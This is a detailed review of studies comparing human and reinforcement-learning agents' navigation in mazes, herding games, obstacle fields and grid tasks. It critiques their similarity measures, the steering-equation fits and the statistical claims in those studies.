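For the test, Colbert and Saeedi cut each trip into overlapping snippets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 time steps, shifted every snippet to start from the same point, and then compared two sets of snippets.

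1. Draw 1,000 snippets from each set and calculate the MMD between the two samples. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Take a low or middle value from these results as the test statistic, δ. With the sensitivity setting α at 0.10, a tenth of the results lie below δ.
3. Pool the two sets, draw both samples from the pool and calculate the MMD, again 1,000 times.
4. Report p, the share of the pooled results that are greater than δ.

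If the two sets have the same distribution, pooling changes nothing and p is near 1 − α, which is 90 per cent here. The more the sets differ, the larger δ becomes and the closer p gets to zero. Colbert and Saeedi use p as a grade of similarity, whereas statisticians normally use a p-value to decide whether to reject the idea that two groups are the same. Values of p are comparable only if they were obtained with the same settings. With 4-step snippets, for example, the trained agent's p fell from 74 to 36 per cent as α rose from 0.10 to 0.50.

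The script scored 0.0 per cent in all twelve combinations of snippet length and α. In seven of the twelve, the trained agent scored higher against the pooled snippets of both people than the two people scored against each other. These seven were all six combinations with snippets of 4 or 8 steps and one of the six with longer snippets. With 4-step snippets and α at 0.10, for example, the agent scored 74.2 per cent and the people scored 70.1.

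The two comparisons are not alike, so they don't show that the agent moved more like a human than the humans did. The agent was compared with a mixture of two people, while each person was compared with only one other. It is easier to be close to a mixture. If three players all differ equally, with an MMD of 1 between any two of them, the geometry of the measure means that the MMD between one player and the pool of the other two is only 0.75. A third person would have had the same advantage as the agent. A fairer test would compare the agent with each player separately, or compare a third person with the pool.

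Two players provide only one distance between people, which is not enough to estimate how much such distances vary from pair to pair. Forty mazes and thousands of random draws make that distance more precise, but estimating the variation would require more players. The results show that the trained agent's short movements were much closer to these two players' than the script's were, and that two people can differ about as much as an agent differs from their mixture. They cannot show where the agent falls within the human range. The snippets also reveal little about routes, since even a 32-step snippet covers less than a fifth of the time either person spent on an average segment of the maze.

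Colbert and Saeedi then applied the test to recordings from the video-game study by Devlin and colleagues, where people resembled other people far more than either agent did. With 4-step snippets and α at 0.10, the human comparison scored 90.5 per cent and the two agents 19.6 and 8.6. The 100 human recordings were anonymous, so the researchers split them at random into two halves. Drawing both halves from the same pool of players all but guarantees a score near 90 per cent. The agents therefore faced a stricter standard than the agent in the maze study, where the human comparison was between two individuals, who can differ a great deal. The ranking of the two agents is more informative than their distance from the human score, and it agrees with the verdict of the human judges.

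### Herding with three kinds of partner

In their November 2026 herding experiment, bin Kamruddin and colleagues used a map of commonly visited places to compare three ways of choosing the next cow.

- The *heuristic* partner, whose rule came from human players, went for the cow at the smallest angle from its own position, as measured from the centre of the field, and left cows closer to its teammate alone. If two cows were nearly in line with the centre, it fetched the farther one and collected the nearer on the way. In earlier work with one herder and three cows, a version of this rule predicted people's order of choice in about 79 per cent of trials.
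- The *self-play* partner learned by PPO alongside copies of itself.
- The *human-sensitive* partner had the same network, reward and amount of training, but learned alongside the heuristic partner.

Pairs of people had already done the same 18 trials. For each trial, the researchers divided the field into cells and marked those that contained more than ten recorded human positions. A partner's overlap score was higher when more of its path lay in marked cells. The heuristic partner scored 0.069 higher than the human-sensitive one, which scored 0.049 higher than the self-play one.

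The order is unsurprising, since the heuristic came from people doing this kind of task. Training with a stand-in for a human teammate closed roughly two-fifths of the gap, even without any reward for resembling people.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The game recorded positions 50 times a second, so if the maps used every record, one person spending a quarter of a second in a cell was enough to mark it as typical. The score also ignores the order in which a herder visits cells. The researchers could leave one person out of the map and score that person against it, to show whether the full gap between the heuristic and self-play partners is large compared with the differences between people.

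They also used DTW to compare the order in which herders worked on the cows. With five cows, the heuristic partner was again closest to human choices, by 0.029 over the human-sensitive partner and 0.060 over the self-play partner. They divided the DTW distance by the product of the two recordings' lengths, which grows faster than the distance as trials get longer. Comparing partners on the same trials is therefore more reliable than comparing three-cow trials with five-cow trials.

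Bin Kamruddin and colleagues compared overlap scores, not how quickly the teams finished, so it is unclear whether the more human-like partners made better teammates. The students' own choices are only weak evidence. With five cows, students made more typical choices alongside the heuristic partner than alongside the human-sensitive one, by 0.052. Those who worked with the self-play partner, the least human-like of the three, did not differ reliably from either group.

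## Steering around obstacles: a comparison of 192 people and 20 agents

In the obstacle-field study, *Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the researchers counted routes, compared the agents' average path with the band of human paths, and measured sideways distances. They then fitted the same steering equation to every human and agent path to see whether the two groups respond to targets and obstacles in the same way.

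### The crossings

The researchers scattered the blue cylinders at random to make 18 layouts. Each trip started five metres to the left or right of the centre line. The target stood 32 metres further up the field, on the centre line or 12 metres to the left or right of it. Two starts, three targets and 18 layouts make 108 combinations, which the researchers call *scenarios*.

They sorted the scenarios into three route types. On a *near-side* route, the start and target are on the same side of the field, and the traveller shifts seven metres sideways. A *middle* route ends on the centre line and requires a shift of five metres. A *far-side* route crosses to the other side and requires a shift of 17 metres.

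The researchers recruited 205 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirteen did not finish, which left 192. Each person received three of the 18 layouts, which produced 18 scenarios, and crossed each scenario six times. On average, 32 people crossed each scenario, and together the participants completed more than 20,000 crossings.

The twenty agents were the PPO agents that received the target's direction and distance as well as the beams. For the first three million of their five million training steps, the agent and the target started at random places. For the last two million, or 40 per cent of the training, they started on opposite sides of the field, much as in the test. By comparison, people had five practice crossings.

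At ten metres a second, even the longest straight line from start to target takes less than four seconds, but the average trip took six. People must have spent about two seconds of a typical trip without moving forward, perhaps turning on the spot or deciding where to go. The researchers compared positions rather than times, so their path results do not show whether the agents also paused.

### Where people took more than one route

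The researchers called a route *preferred* in a scenario if a group took it on at least 10 per cent of its trips there. People had more than one preferred route in 45 of the 108 scenarios (41.67 per cent), and agents did in 30 (27.78 per cent). People had three preferred routes in nine scenarios, while agents never had more than two.

The two groups had exactly the same preferred routes in 79 scenarios, or 73.15 per cent. Most of these matches were in scenarios where people had only one preferred route. The agents matched people in 58 of those 63 scenarios, but in only 21 of the 45 where people had two or three. So the agents usually found the obvious route when there was one, but often missed some of the routes people preferred when there wasn't.

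The researchers counted the routes by hand and mention no second count by someone who did not know which paths were human. In a sparse field, observers may disagree about whether two paths past a group of cylinders are different routes. The 10 per cent threshold also affects the two groups differently. Two agents out of twenty are enough to establish a route, whereas among 32 people it takes three or four who always go that way. Because this makes it easier for the agents' less common routes to count, the threshold is unlikely to explain why agents had fewer routes.

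### Distances between paths

The average sideways distances give a similar picture.

| Route type | A person and an agent | Two people | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-side | 1.3 m | 1.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Middle | 1.3 m | 1.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Far-side | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | 0.7 m |

The table gives these averages in metres, which fit the size of the field and the width of the obstacles. The article states no unit for them, and its worked examples are in centimetres, such as 2.69 cm for one participant, but centimetres cannot be right. The cylinders are half a metre wide, so two trips that pass a cylinder on different sides are at least 50 centimetres apart there. Because players turn slowly for their speed, the trips also stay apart for many metres before and after it. People split between routes in so many scenarios that the average could not be as low as one or two centimetres.

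On near-side and far-side routes, people's paths were further from one another than from the agents' paths. On middle routes, the two distances were equal. An agent can produce the first result just by staying near the middle of the human paths, so that result does not make the agents more humanlike than people.

If people's sideways positions follow a bell curve, an average distance of 1.6 metres between two people, as on the near-side routes, implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres. A path exactly down the middle would then be, on average, 1.1 metres from a person's path. The agents' figure of 1.3 metres lies between 1.1 and 1.6, as one would expect if they keep fairly close to the centre of the human paths and do not spread out as people do.

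The study's clearest result is that people's paths varied more than agents' paths. On average, two people's paths were two to three times as far apart as two agents', depending on the route type, and the difference was statistically reliable for all three types. Both groups varied most on far-side routes, which are longer and offer more chances to diverge. People varied least on middle routes, and agents varied least on near-side routes. The agents' averages for the three types differed by less than ten centimetres.

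Some of the extra variation among people is expected, since all 20 agents had the same design and were trained with the same reward. The result therefore shows that retraining this design with new seeds does not produce as wide a range of paths as people take. Agents trained with different rewards, some with a heavier penalty for collisions and some with a stronger incentive to hurry, might vary more.

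### How easy it is to fall inside the band

Across the 108 scenarios, an average of 98.45 per cent of the agents' mean path lay inside the human band. The figure was above 98 per cent in 101 scenarios. In one scenario it was only 25.6 per cent, because most agents went around the obstacles while most people went almost straight between them.

The researchers call the band a 95 per cent confidence interval, but its limits enclose individual positions, so it stays wide however many people take part. The usual confidence interval for an average shows how precisely the average is estimated, and it narrows as the sample grows.

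With a standard deviation of 1.4 metres, the band extends about 2.7 metres to each side of the average human path. A confidence interval for the average of 32 people would extend only half a metre to each side. If the agents' average path ran two metres to the left of the human average for the whole trip, it would score 100 per cent on the researchers' measure, even though an ordinary statistical test would find a clear difference.

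In a later herding study, *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task*, an overlapping group of researchers (Bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues, 2024) scored a steering model and a real person's path against a 90 per cent band around the average human path. The model's paths lay inside the band for 80.2 per cent of their length, and the person's path for only 31.7 per cent. That person's path was further from the average than 90 per cent of the others, so outscoring it is a low bar for the model, but the result shows that a real human path can score badly on a measure that rewards closeness to the average. In one layout, people had split between two routes, and the researchers gave each route its own average and band. The researchers in the obstacle-field study did not separate the routes for their band.

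The researchers discarded any trajectory that was more than 1.2 times the average length for its scenario or took more than 20 seconds, which removed less than 5 per cent of the total. The length limit is fairly lenient, since a 32-metre trip along a single smooth arc would have to bulge about nine metres to one side to become a fifth longer. Most of the discarded trips probably came from people, because the agents varied so little. Keeping these extreme trips would probably have increased the distances among people's trajectories and widened the gap in variation between the two groups.

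The data also exclude collisions, because a trip restarted if the person or agent hit an obstacle. The results therefore describe only successful crossings, and the article does not report how often either group failed.

The researchers' summary that the agents moved in a way "relatively indistinguishable from human agents" is therefore too strong for the groups as a whole. Someone might well mistake a single agent path for a human one, but if shown all the paths through one scenario, they could often tell the groups apart by the spread alone. The researchers note that this difference is clearly visible in their plots.

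### An equation for steering

To explain the paths, the researchers used a model of human walking from *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection* (Fajen, Warren and colleagues, 2003). For that paper, people walked around a 12-metre room wearing a headset that showed a virtual scene. After they had walked one metre, a goal appeared at a set angle and distance. They turned towards it more sharply the further it was to the side and the closer it was. In another experiment, people walked towards a goal straight ahead, and an obstacle appeared near their path. They turned away from it more sharply when it was close and nearly in line with the direction they were walking.

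The researchers put these observations into one equation:

φ̈ = −β φ̇ − γ (φ − θg)(e^(−c₁ dg) + c₂) + Σ ε (φ − θᵢ) e^(−c₃ |φ − θᵢ|) e^(−c₄ dᵢ)

Here φ is the walker's heading, φ̇ is how fast the heading changes (the turning rate), and φ̈ is how fast the turning rate changes (the angular acceleration). The goal lies in direction θg at distance dg, and obstacle i lies in direction θᵢ at distance dᵢ. Angles increase to the right. The right-hand side is the sum of a resistance to turning, a pull towards the goal and a push away from each obstacle.

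- The term −β φ̇ is the *damping*. It opposes whatever turn is under way, and the faster the turn, the stronger the opposition. Without it, the walker would swing past the goal's direction and back again.
- The term with γ is the *attraction* to the goal. If the goal is to the right of the heading, φ − θg is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the acceleration positive, so the walker turns right. The pull grows in proportion to the angle. It weakens with distance at a rate set by c₁, but c₂ keeps it from disappearing, so a distant goal still draws the walker.
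- The term with ε is the *repulsion* from an obstacle, and the sum runs over all the obstacles. An obstacle on the right makes φ − θᵢ negative, and since this term has a plus sign, the walker turns left. The push is strongest when the obstacle is just under nine degrees off the heading, and it fades at larger angles and distances at rates set by c₃ and c₄.

In the equation, the walker passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on which influence is stronger as the walker approaches it. The equation doesn't include a plan or a map.

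Fajen and colleagues best matched the walks to a goal with β = 3.25, γ = 7.5, c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.4, and the walks past an obstacle with ε = 198, c₃ = 6.5 and c₄ = 0.8. Distances are in metres and angles in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees).

In this example, a walker is heading straight up the room at one metre a second and is not yet turning. The goal is 20 degrees (0.349 radians) to the right and eight metres away. An obstacle is 10 degrees (0.175 radians) to the right and four metres away.

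1. The damping is zero, because the walker is not turning.
2. The goal contributes 7.5 × 0.349 × (e^(−3.2) + 0.4), which is 1.15 radians per second squared, or 66 degrees per second squared, to the right.
3. The obstacle contributes 198 × 0.175 × e^(−1.13) × e^(−3.2), which is 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, per second squared, to the left.
4. The total is 40 degrees per second squared to the right. After a tenth of a second, the walker is turning right at four degrees a second.
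5. In the next tenth of a second, the damping opposes this turn with 3.25 × 4, or 13 degrees per second squared. The obstacle is also slightly nearer and pushes slightly harder, so the total falls to about 25.

If the obstacle had been two metres away instead of four, it would have pushed the walker left at 129 degrees per second squared, about twice the pull of the goal. The walker would have turned left at first and might have gone round the outside.

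Fajen and colleagues also tested the equation on new scenes, with an obstacle between the walker's heading and a goal 15 degrees to one side. It correctly predicted that people would cut inside the obstacle more often when the gap between obstacle and goal was wider and when the goal was nearer. But with the values fitted to the simple walks, the equation switched to the inside path at a gap of seven to ten degrees, while people switched at two to four. The researchers could correct this by doubling c₄, which reduced the influence of distant obstacles.

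### Fitting the equation to each trip

The obstacle-field researchers kept c₁ to c₄ at their original values and looked for the damping, attraction and repulsion that best reproduced each recorded trajectory. They used differential evolution, in which a program starts with many candidate sets of the three numbers, simulates a trip with each, and uses dynamic time warping to measure how far the simulated path is from the recorded one. The program then mixes the better candidates to make new ones and repeats until the match stops improving. The researchers averaged the results over each person's or agent's trips to get a characteristic set of values for that individual.

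The researchers then compared the values across the three route types.

| Fitted value | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Damping, β | Lower on middle than on far-side routes | Lowest on middle routes, highest on near-side |
| Attraction to the goal, γ | No reliable difference | Highest on middle routes, lowest on far-side |
| Repulsion from obstacles, ε | Lower on far-side than on middle routes | Highest on middle routes, lowest on far-side |

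On middle routes, people and agents both combined strong repulsion with weak damping. The researchers suggest that a short trip leaves less time for gentle corrections, so both steer away from obstacles more abruptly. On far-side routes, both have more room to turn early and pass close to the cylinders.

People and agents differed most clearly in their attraction to the goal. The agents' attraction was about 50 units lower on near-side routes than on middle ones, and about 82 units lower on far-side routes. The researchers found no reliable change for people. The fitted values, like the paths, also varied far more among people than among agents. The researchers take both results as signs that the agents were more finely tuned to each kind of route.

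A reliable change in one group but not the other is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it looks. The agents' values varied so little that a modest shift was detectable with only twenty agents, but a shift of the same size would have been harder to detect in the more scattered human values. The human data did not show a change (p = 0.15), but this result does not establish how large a change could have gone undetected. The degrees of freedom in the tests on fitted values also correspond to 182 people rather than 192, and the main text does not explain the missing ten.

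The keyboard may account for part of the agents' pattern. In the equation, the pull of the goal grows steadily with its angle. In the game, holding down a turning key produces the same turn whether the target is slightly or far off to the side. Measured from straight up the field, the target starts 9 degrees to the side on middle routes, 12 degrees on near-side routes and 28 degrees on far-side routes. If an agent presses the key the same way each time, the best-fitting attraction has to be smaller when the angle is larger. Attraction would then be highest on middle routes and lowest on far-side routes, which is the order the researchers found. People used the same kind of keys, so a similar effect may be present in their data but hidden by the scatter. Researchers could test this by using a joystick or by giving the model a fixed turning response.

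The size of the fitted values is also hard to interpret. A shift of 82 units is more than ten times the whole attraction of 7.5 that Fajen and colleagues found in walkers, who moved at about one metre a second. People and agents moved through the obstacle field at ten metres a second. To follow the same path ten times as fast, the damping in the equation must be ten times as large, and the attraction and repulsion a hundred times as large. The fitted values can therefore be compared between people and agents in this game, but not with the values for walking.

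Different combinations of parameter values can also produce nearly the same path. When damping is strong, doubling both the damping and the attraction leaves the turning rate almost unchanged, because the stronger pull meets stronger resistance. Some of the scatter in the human values may therefore come from the fitting rather than from differences in how people steer. The researchers could estimate how much by simulating trips with known values, adding noise and checking how well the fitting recovers those values.

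### What a good fit shows about the network

The researchers conclude that the agents' policies approximated the simple dynamics that the equation expresses. They base this on the equation's ability to describe human paths, the closeness of the agents' paths to typical human ones, and the ability of neural networks to approximate almost any function. They do not claim to have found the equation inside the network, and their results would not support that claim.

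Adjusting three numbers separately for each trip lets the equation fit many different paths. Most trips in this task were smooth curves past a few thin cylinders, and many other steering rules would produce similar curves. For example, a program that planned the shortest safe path in advance would also head for the target and curve around the obstacles. To support the equation over such an alternative, researchers would have to fit both and test which better predicts trips not used in the fitting.

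Bin Kamruddin and colleagues ran part of this test in their 2024 herding study. They adapted the equation so that the walker heads for a point 6.5 metres behind a cow, set its values using 12 starting arrangements, and then predicted the paths for three others. The 80.2 per cent score comes from those new arrangements, so it is better evidence than a fit to known paths. The model was less accurate about pace. Its simulated trips averaged 35.4 seconds, and the human trips 25.1. The researchers report no significant difference in time, but they compared only four cases, and the model was slower in every one. They also did not compare the model with another steering model.

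The agents' changing attraction is also evidence against taking the equation literally. Each agent used one network for all three route types, so if that network worked like the equation with fixed values, one value of γ should have fitted all three about equally well. But the best value differed markedly between them. The equation may still usefully summarize each type of trip, but with a single set of values it leaves out something systematic about how the agents steer.

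Some of the similarity between people and agents may have nothing to do with learning. Both controlled the same virtual body, with the same forward speed and the same limits on turning speed and turning acceleration. Fajen and colleagues intended their equation to describe how a walker with a physical body behaves when moving through a scene, not a program that the walker runs. In the obstacle field, part of the damping in the equation probably comes from the game's own limit on turning, which would affect any player.

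The agents' inputs are another reason for doubt. The equation uses the distance to each obstacle and the current turning rate. As the article describes them, the eleven beams detect what they hit but not how far away it is. The network also has no memory and does not receive the turning rate as an input. It could estimate the distance to a cylinder only roughly, for instance from the number of beams the cylinder blocks. With beams nine degrees apart, a half-metre cylinder can block two of them only when it is within about three metres. The network may have learned a different, cruder rule that produces similar paths at this speed and obstacle spacing.

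Researchers could run a more direct test by placing an agent at a fixed spot, varying the angle of the target and the position of one cylinder, and recording how often the policy turns left or right. They could then compare the results with the curves in the equation. Fajen and colleagues established the shape of those curves in people in much the same way, by making goals and obstacles appear at chosen angles and distances. The crossings in the obstacle field were not designed to separate these influences.

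### Complex tasks and hybrid agents

The researchers expect this degree of similarity only in simple tasks like the obstacle field, which has one goal, an easily defined reward and usually one good way through. They warn that in tasks with several sub-goals or many equally good solutions, a highly tuned policy can quickly move away from what people prefer, or even from what they can do. A human partner may then find the agent hard to predict and have to adapt to it completely. They also point out that an agent that stays within the human range, as it did here, does not reproduce the variety of human behaviour. Developers who wanted cautious and bold agents would have to design a separate reward for each, whereas with a steering equation they could change one or two numbers.

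An equation has the opposite weakness, because someone has to understand the task well enough to write it down. The researchers therefore favour a combination in which reinforcement learning makes the decisions and an equation produces the movements. Patil, Nalepka and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Perceptual-Motor Primitives for Better Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this in a herding game seen from above. Two herders had to keep four drifting animals inside a zone for ten seconds. The researchers compared three designs:

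- An equation moved each herder, and a fixed rule told it to chase the animal furthest from the zone among those nearer to it than to its partner. This succeeded in 26.67 per cent of trials.
- The same rule chose the animal, and a network trained with PPO produced the movement. This succeeded in 98.33 per cent.
- A network trained with PPO chose the animal, and the equation produced the movement. This succeeded in every trial.

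The first hybrid learned the game in 25 million training steps and the second in 10 million. Versions that left both jobs to neural networks had not learned it after more than 100 million. However, Patil and colleagues trained twenty agents of each hybrid type and tested only the best three. The first design also used a simplified equation that left out the circling movements experienced people use to hold a herd together.

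Although the hybrids were highly successful and their trial times were comparable to those of expert pairs, they were not humanlike, because they spent far less time than experts circling the herd. *Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* nevertheless cites this experiment as evidence that hybrids capture expert players' behaviour better than a hand-made rule does.

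A later study of the same approach, *Scaffolding Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents using Dynamical Perceptual-Motor Primitives*, reports that hybrids that learned only the decisions trained faster than ordinary agents and performed better alongside simulated novices and experts. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues describe earlier research in which hybrids with learned decisions did better in simulation, but people preferred playing with partners that followed a simple rule and performed better with them.

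## Directions or landmarks: strategy in unfamiliar grids

People in the obstacle field could see the target, so their paths showed how they steered but not how they would find a place that was out of sight. Visitors to an unfamiliar city often face that harder problem. From a glance at a map, they may remember roughly where the station is and where a few landmarks are, but they know little about the streets in between. Lan and colleagues turned this situation into a simple game. Over three experiments, 501 people played it, and the researchers trained agents on an equivalent version. (The article gives the total as 401, but its numbers for the separate experiments add up to 501.)

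Researchers wanted to know when navigators use each of two strategies. In a *vector-based* strategy, a traveller estimates the direction of the goal and heads that way, such as north-east towards the station. In a *transition-based* strategy, the traveller uses knowledge of which places adjoin each other, such as that the bakery leads to the square and the square to the station. One model of this knowledge is the successor representation, which stores how likely each place is to lead to every other. The vector-based strategy works on unknown ground but can lead to a wall. A traveller can get round the wall with the transition-based strategy, but only where they have learned the connections. In *Structuring knowledge with cognitive maps and cognitive graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues (2021) argue that the same person may have both kinds of knowledge and use one or the other depending on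 the surroundings and the task.

### One trial, move by move

The game takes place on an 8-by-8 grid, where each square has a picture of a different object. Every trial has new pictures in new places, so nothing a player learns about one grid helps in the next.

A trial starts with a map-reading phase. The player sees the grid from above with the objects hidden and clicks on 16 blue squares, one after another. Each click reveals a landmark for up to three seconds. There are 2, 4, 8 or 16 different landmarks, so the player sees each one eight times when there are 2 and once when there are 16. A yellow square then reveals the goal. In the "cluttered" version of the game, the map also shows eight boulders, one in each row and column.

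The player then starts four steps from the goal, on a square they have not seen before. The screen shows the object on the current square, a reminder of the goal and two sets of buttons. One set is four arrows, and the other is pictures of the four neighbouring squares in shuffled positions. An arrow shows only the direction of a move, and a picture shows only the object it leads to. The player can reach the same four squares with either set, and after each move an animation shows which way they went and what they reached.

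Suppose the goal is a kettle in column 6, row 6, counting from the bottom left. One landmark is a guitar in column 5, row 5. The player starts on a shoe in column 4, row 4, without knowing where in the grid the shoe is.

1. None of the neighbouring pictures is familiar. The kettle was towards the top right of the map, so the player is probably below it or to its left. They click the right arrow and land on a hat.
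2. The pictures now show the shoe, the guitar and two unfamiliar objects. The player remembers that the guitar was close to the kettle and clicks it, without needing to know that it is the square above.
3. The player now knows where they are. The kettle is one column to the right and one row up, so they click the right arrow again.
4. The kettle appears among the pictures. The player clicks it and the trial ends.

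Players start with 1,000 points, lose 50 for each step and earn 1,000 for reaching the goal. This trial is worth 1,800 points in total. The points count towards a bonus of up to £3.

### What a click reveals

Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2024) wrote in an earlier conference paper, *Zero-shot spatial planning in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, that the choice of button "revealed whether they were focusing on goal direction or state transitions". They were less consistent in the 2025 article, writing in one place that the choice let them infer which strategy a player was likely using, and in others that it let them determine whether the player was focusing on the direction or on the next object. "Infer" is the better word, because the same click can come from different kinds of knowledge.

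The click on the guitar counts as transition-based, but the player had never travelled from the guitar to the kettle. They chose the guitar because they remembered where both objects were on the map, so they relied on positions rather than connections. They only had to recognise the goal to click on the kettle. A player could also use an arrow because they had learned a connection, such as "going up from the hat leads to the guitar".

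The buttons show whether a player selected a move by its direction or by the object it led to, which the path alone can't show. All four moves in the example would look the same on a map whichever buttons the player used.

The researchers compared how often people used pictures to reach goals, landmarks and other squares. This comparison would show some link between pictures and landmarks in almost anyone who understood the buttons. Players have no reason to choose an unfamiliar picture, so sensible players will mostly click pictures they recognise, which lead to landmarks and goals, whereas an arrow can lead anywhere. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they separated the two strategies artificially and that people probably blend them in everyday navigation.

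### What people did

In the first experiment, 100 people played in an open grid and another 100 in a cluttered one. Each person played eight trials in each of four conditions. The researchers analysed the logarithm of the number of steps, so a coefficient of 0.098, for example, means that people took e^0.098, or 1.10, times as many steps.

- *Both*: arrows and pictures were available at every step. People took the fewest steps in this condition.
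- *Directions only*: only the arrows worked. People took about 10 per cent more steps than with both.
- *States only*: only the pictures worked. People took about 88 per cent more steps.
- *Random alternation*: the computer chose at each step whether the arrows or the pictures worked. People took about 32 per cent more steps.

Lan and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithms. These conversions assume natural logarithms, the default in Julia, the programming language they used for this analysis. In base 10, the agents' largest coefficient, 1.29, would mean that an agent that usually needed ten steps took 195 without arrows, which is implausible because the program stopped every trial at 200 steps.

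It makes sense that people did much worse with only pictures, because choosing among four unfamiliar objects is a guess. Random alternation shows that it also matters when each kind of button is available. In the open grid, the computer offered arrows 75 per cent of the time, close to the 73.8 per cent of moves for which people with a free choice used them, so much of the drop in performance there probably came from having the wrong buttons at the wrong time. In the cluttered grid, the computer offered arrows only half the time, while people with a free choice used them for 63.6 per cent of their moves, so random alternation changed the proportion of arrows as well as the timing.

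People who could choose freely generally used arrows to cover unknown ground and pictures to reach places they recognised. The odds of using a picture, based on the model's coefficients, were about 67 times as high for a move onto the goal as for a move onto an ordinary square, and about nine times as high for a move onto a landmark. People also used pictures more for squares they had already passed through on that trial, which suggests they were learning the grid as they went.

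People who relied almost entirely on arrows or almost entirely on pictures took more steps than those who mixed them. Lan and colleagues found this pattern in all three experiments, but it does not show that changing the mix would help a particular person. Poor memory could explain part of the pattern, because someone who has forgotten the landmarks will recognise few pictures, use arrows instead, and probably take longer to find the goal.

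### The number and choice of landmarks

For the second experiment, the researchers registered their main predictions in advance and had 100 new people play in cluttered grids with both sets of buttons. The players again preferred arrows overall but chose pictures near landmarks and goals.

The researchers also expected people to do best with a moderate number of landmarks, since 2 might be too few to be useful and 16 too many to remember. But people took about the same number of steps with 2, 4, 8 or 16, and a statistical comparison gave strong evidence that the number made no difference. With more landmarks, players came across one sooner, but they remembered each one less well and their moves improved less once they found one. These effects seem to have cancelled out.

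In the third experiment, 201 people played in open grids on two days. On the second day, about half chose which squares to use their 16 map-reading clicks on, while the computer chose squares at random for the others. After adjusting for performance on the first day, those who chose their own landmarks took about 9 per cent fewer steps. Their landmarks were closer to the centre than random ones and more evenly spread, so any square was likely to be near one. They also remembered the positions better. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of well-placed landmarks from the benefit of choosing them, which may itself improve memory.

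### Twenty agents with imperfect memories

The agents used a 100-unit LSTM and learned by PPO over about 8.4 billion steps, in training that mixed all four conditions and both kinds of grid. People had only 32 trials, but they also had a lifetime of experience navigating other places.

The agents had no map-reading phase. Instead, the program supplied 48 numbers at each step, including estimated coordinates for the goal and for any landmark on the current square or next to it. To imitate human forgetting, the researchers added a random error to each coordinate:

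estimated position = true position + error

The error came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of s. For the goal, s averaged 0.91 squares. For landmarks, it depended on n, the number of times a person would have seen the landmark:

s = m × log(n) + c

On average, m was −0.63 and c was 1.90, so s was 1.9 squares for a landmark that a person would have seen once. If the logarithm is natural, s fell to about 0.6 squares after eight viewings. The researchers varied m, c and the goal error from trial to trial to represent people with better and worse memories.

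The researchers based these values on memory tests in the third experiment, in which people clicked on the square where they thought an object had been. The agents may have remembered somewhat worse than people did. The supplementary figures give people's errors as straight-line distances. If the researchers used those distances as s, the agents' estimates were about 1.25 × s from the true position on average, because they had errors of s in both coordinates.

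The agents also had advantages. They received the exact coordinates of every boulder at every step, while people had to remember the boulders from the map. The agents received information about how unreliable each estimated position was. The program also prevented them from choosing blocked moves, although people lost no points for clicking on one.

### Where people and agents matched

Like people, agents took the fewest steps when both sets of buttons were available, and the other three conditions ranked in the same order as they did for people. Agents with a free choice used arrows for 73.2 per cent of their moves, close to the 73.8 per cent for people. They also switched to pictures in the same places as people did. The odds of using a picture were about 39 times as high for a move onto the goal as for a move onto an ordinary square, and about 11 times as high for a move onto a landmark.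 The number of landmarks made no difference to the agents' performance either.

The closeness of the two overall percentages is less impressive than it looks. Lan and colleagues give 73.8 per cent as the median person's figure, but it is also the average for people in open grids. Half of the agents' test trials were in cluttered grids, where people used arrows less. If the agents' figure covers both kinds of grid, the comparable human average is about 69 per cent.

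The length of the trips also makes a figure in the seventies likely. On a four-step trip, a player who uses arrows until the goal appears and then clicks its picture uses arrows for 75 per cent of the moves. So does a player on an eight-step trip who clicks only one landmark and the goal. Players who navigate differently could therefore have nearly the same percentage of arrow moves.

The switch to pictures near familiar places is better evidence of a shared strategy, because the agents could have ignored the landmarks or used the pictures at random. But the buttons also make this switch more likely. The safest conclusion is that both people and agents used a recognised object when one was next to them and otherwise relied on a direction.

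### Where they differed

Losing one set of buttons cost the agents much more than it cost people.

| Buttons available | Extra steps, people | Extra steps, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows only | 10% | 36% |
| Arrows or pictures, at random | 32% | 51% |
| Pictures only | 88% | 263% |

Each percentage is relative to the same group's steps with both sets of buttons. If the agents needed fewer steps than people in that condition, the same number of extra steps would be a larger percentage for them. The agents' figure for random alternation is less certain than the others because the coefficient, standard error and test statistic that Lan and colleagues report for it are inconsistent.

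A difference in starting points might explain part of the gap, but the agents' trouble with pictures probably has other causes too. People saw photographs of familiar objects, which are easy to recognise again. The agents received each object as a single whole number from 1 to 64, and the numbers changed places on every trial. To recognise a square, a network has to detect that 37 has come up before and treat it as unrelated to 36 or 38. This is awkward for a network that handles its inputs as quantities, and it matters most when the only buttons are pictures.

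The test procedure may have worsened the agents' results. During training, the agents chose their actions with some randomness, but in the test they always took the most probable one. An agent that does this can get stuck repeating the same few moves, especially when it has little information about where to go. Repeating the test with some randomness would show how much of the 263 per cent came from such loops.

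Agents took about 14 per cent more steps in grids with obstacles than in open ones, while Lan and colleagues found no such overall effect in people. However, every agent played in both kinds of grid, whereas the human comparison was between two separate groups of 100, so differences between individuals could have hidden a modest effect.

Losing the pictures also added proportionally more steps for people in cluttered grids than in open ones. The ratio of their steps with arrows only to their steps with both arrows and pictures was about 15 per cent higher in cluttered grids, while the agents' ratio was about 4 per cent lower. The agents' exact knowledge of the boulders could explain this difference, since it let them plan a way round using arrows alone.

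People and agents also differed at landmarks they had already visited on the same trial. When Lan and colleagues' coefficients are added together, an earlier visit made people less likely to use a landmark's picture (0.45 − 1.21 = −0.76) and agents more likely (1.30 − 0.92 = 0.38). Lan and colleagues count it as a similarity that, in both groups, an earlier visit increased the use of pictures more for ordinary squares than for landmarks.

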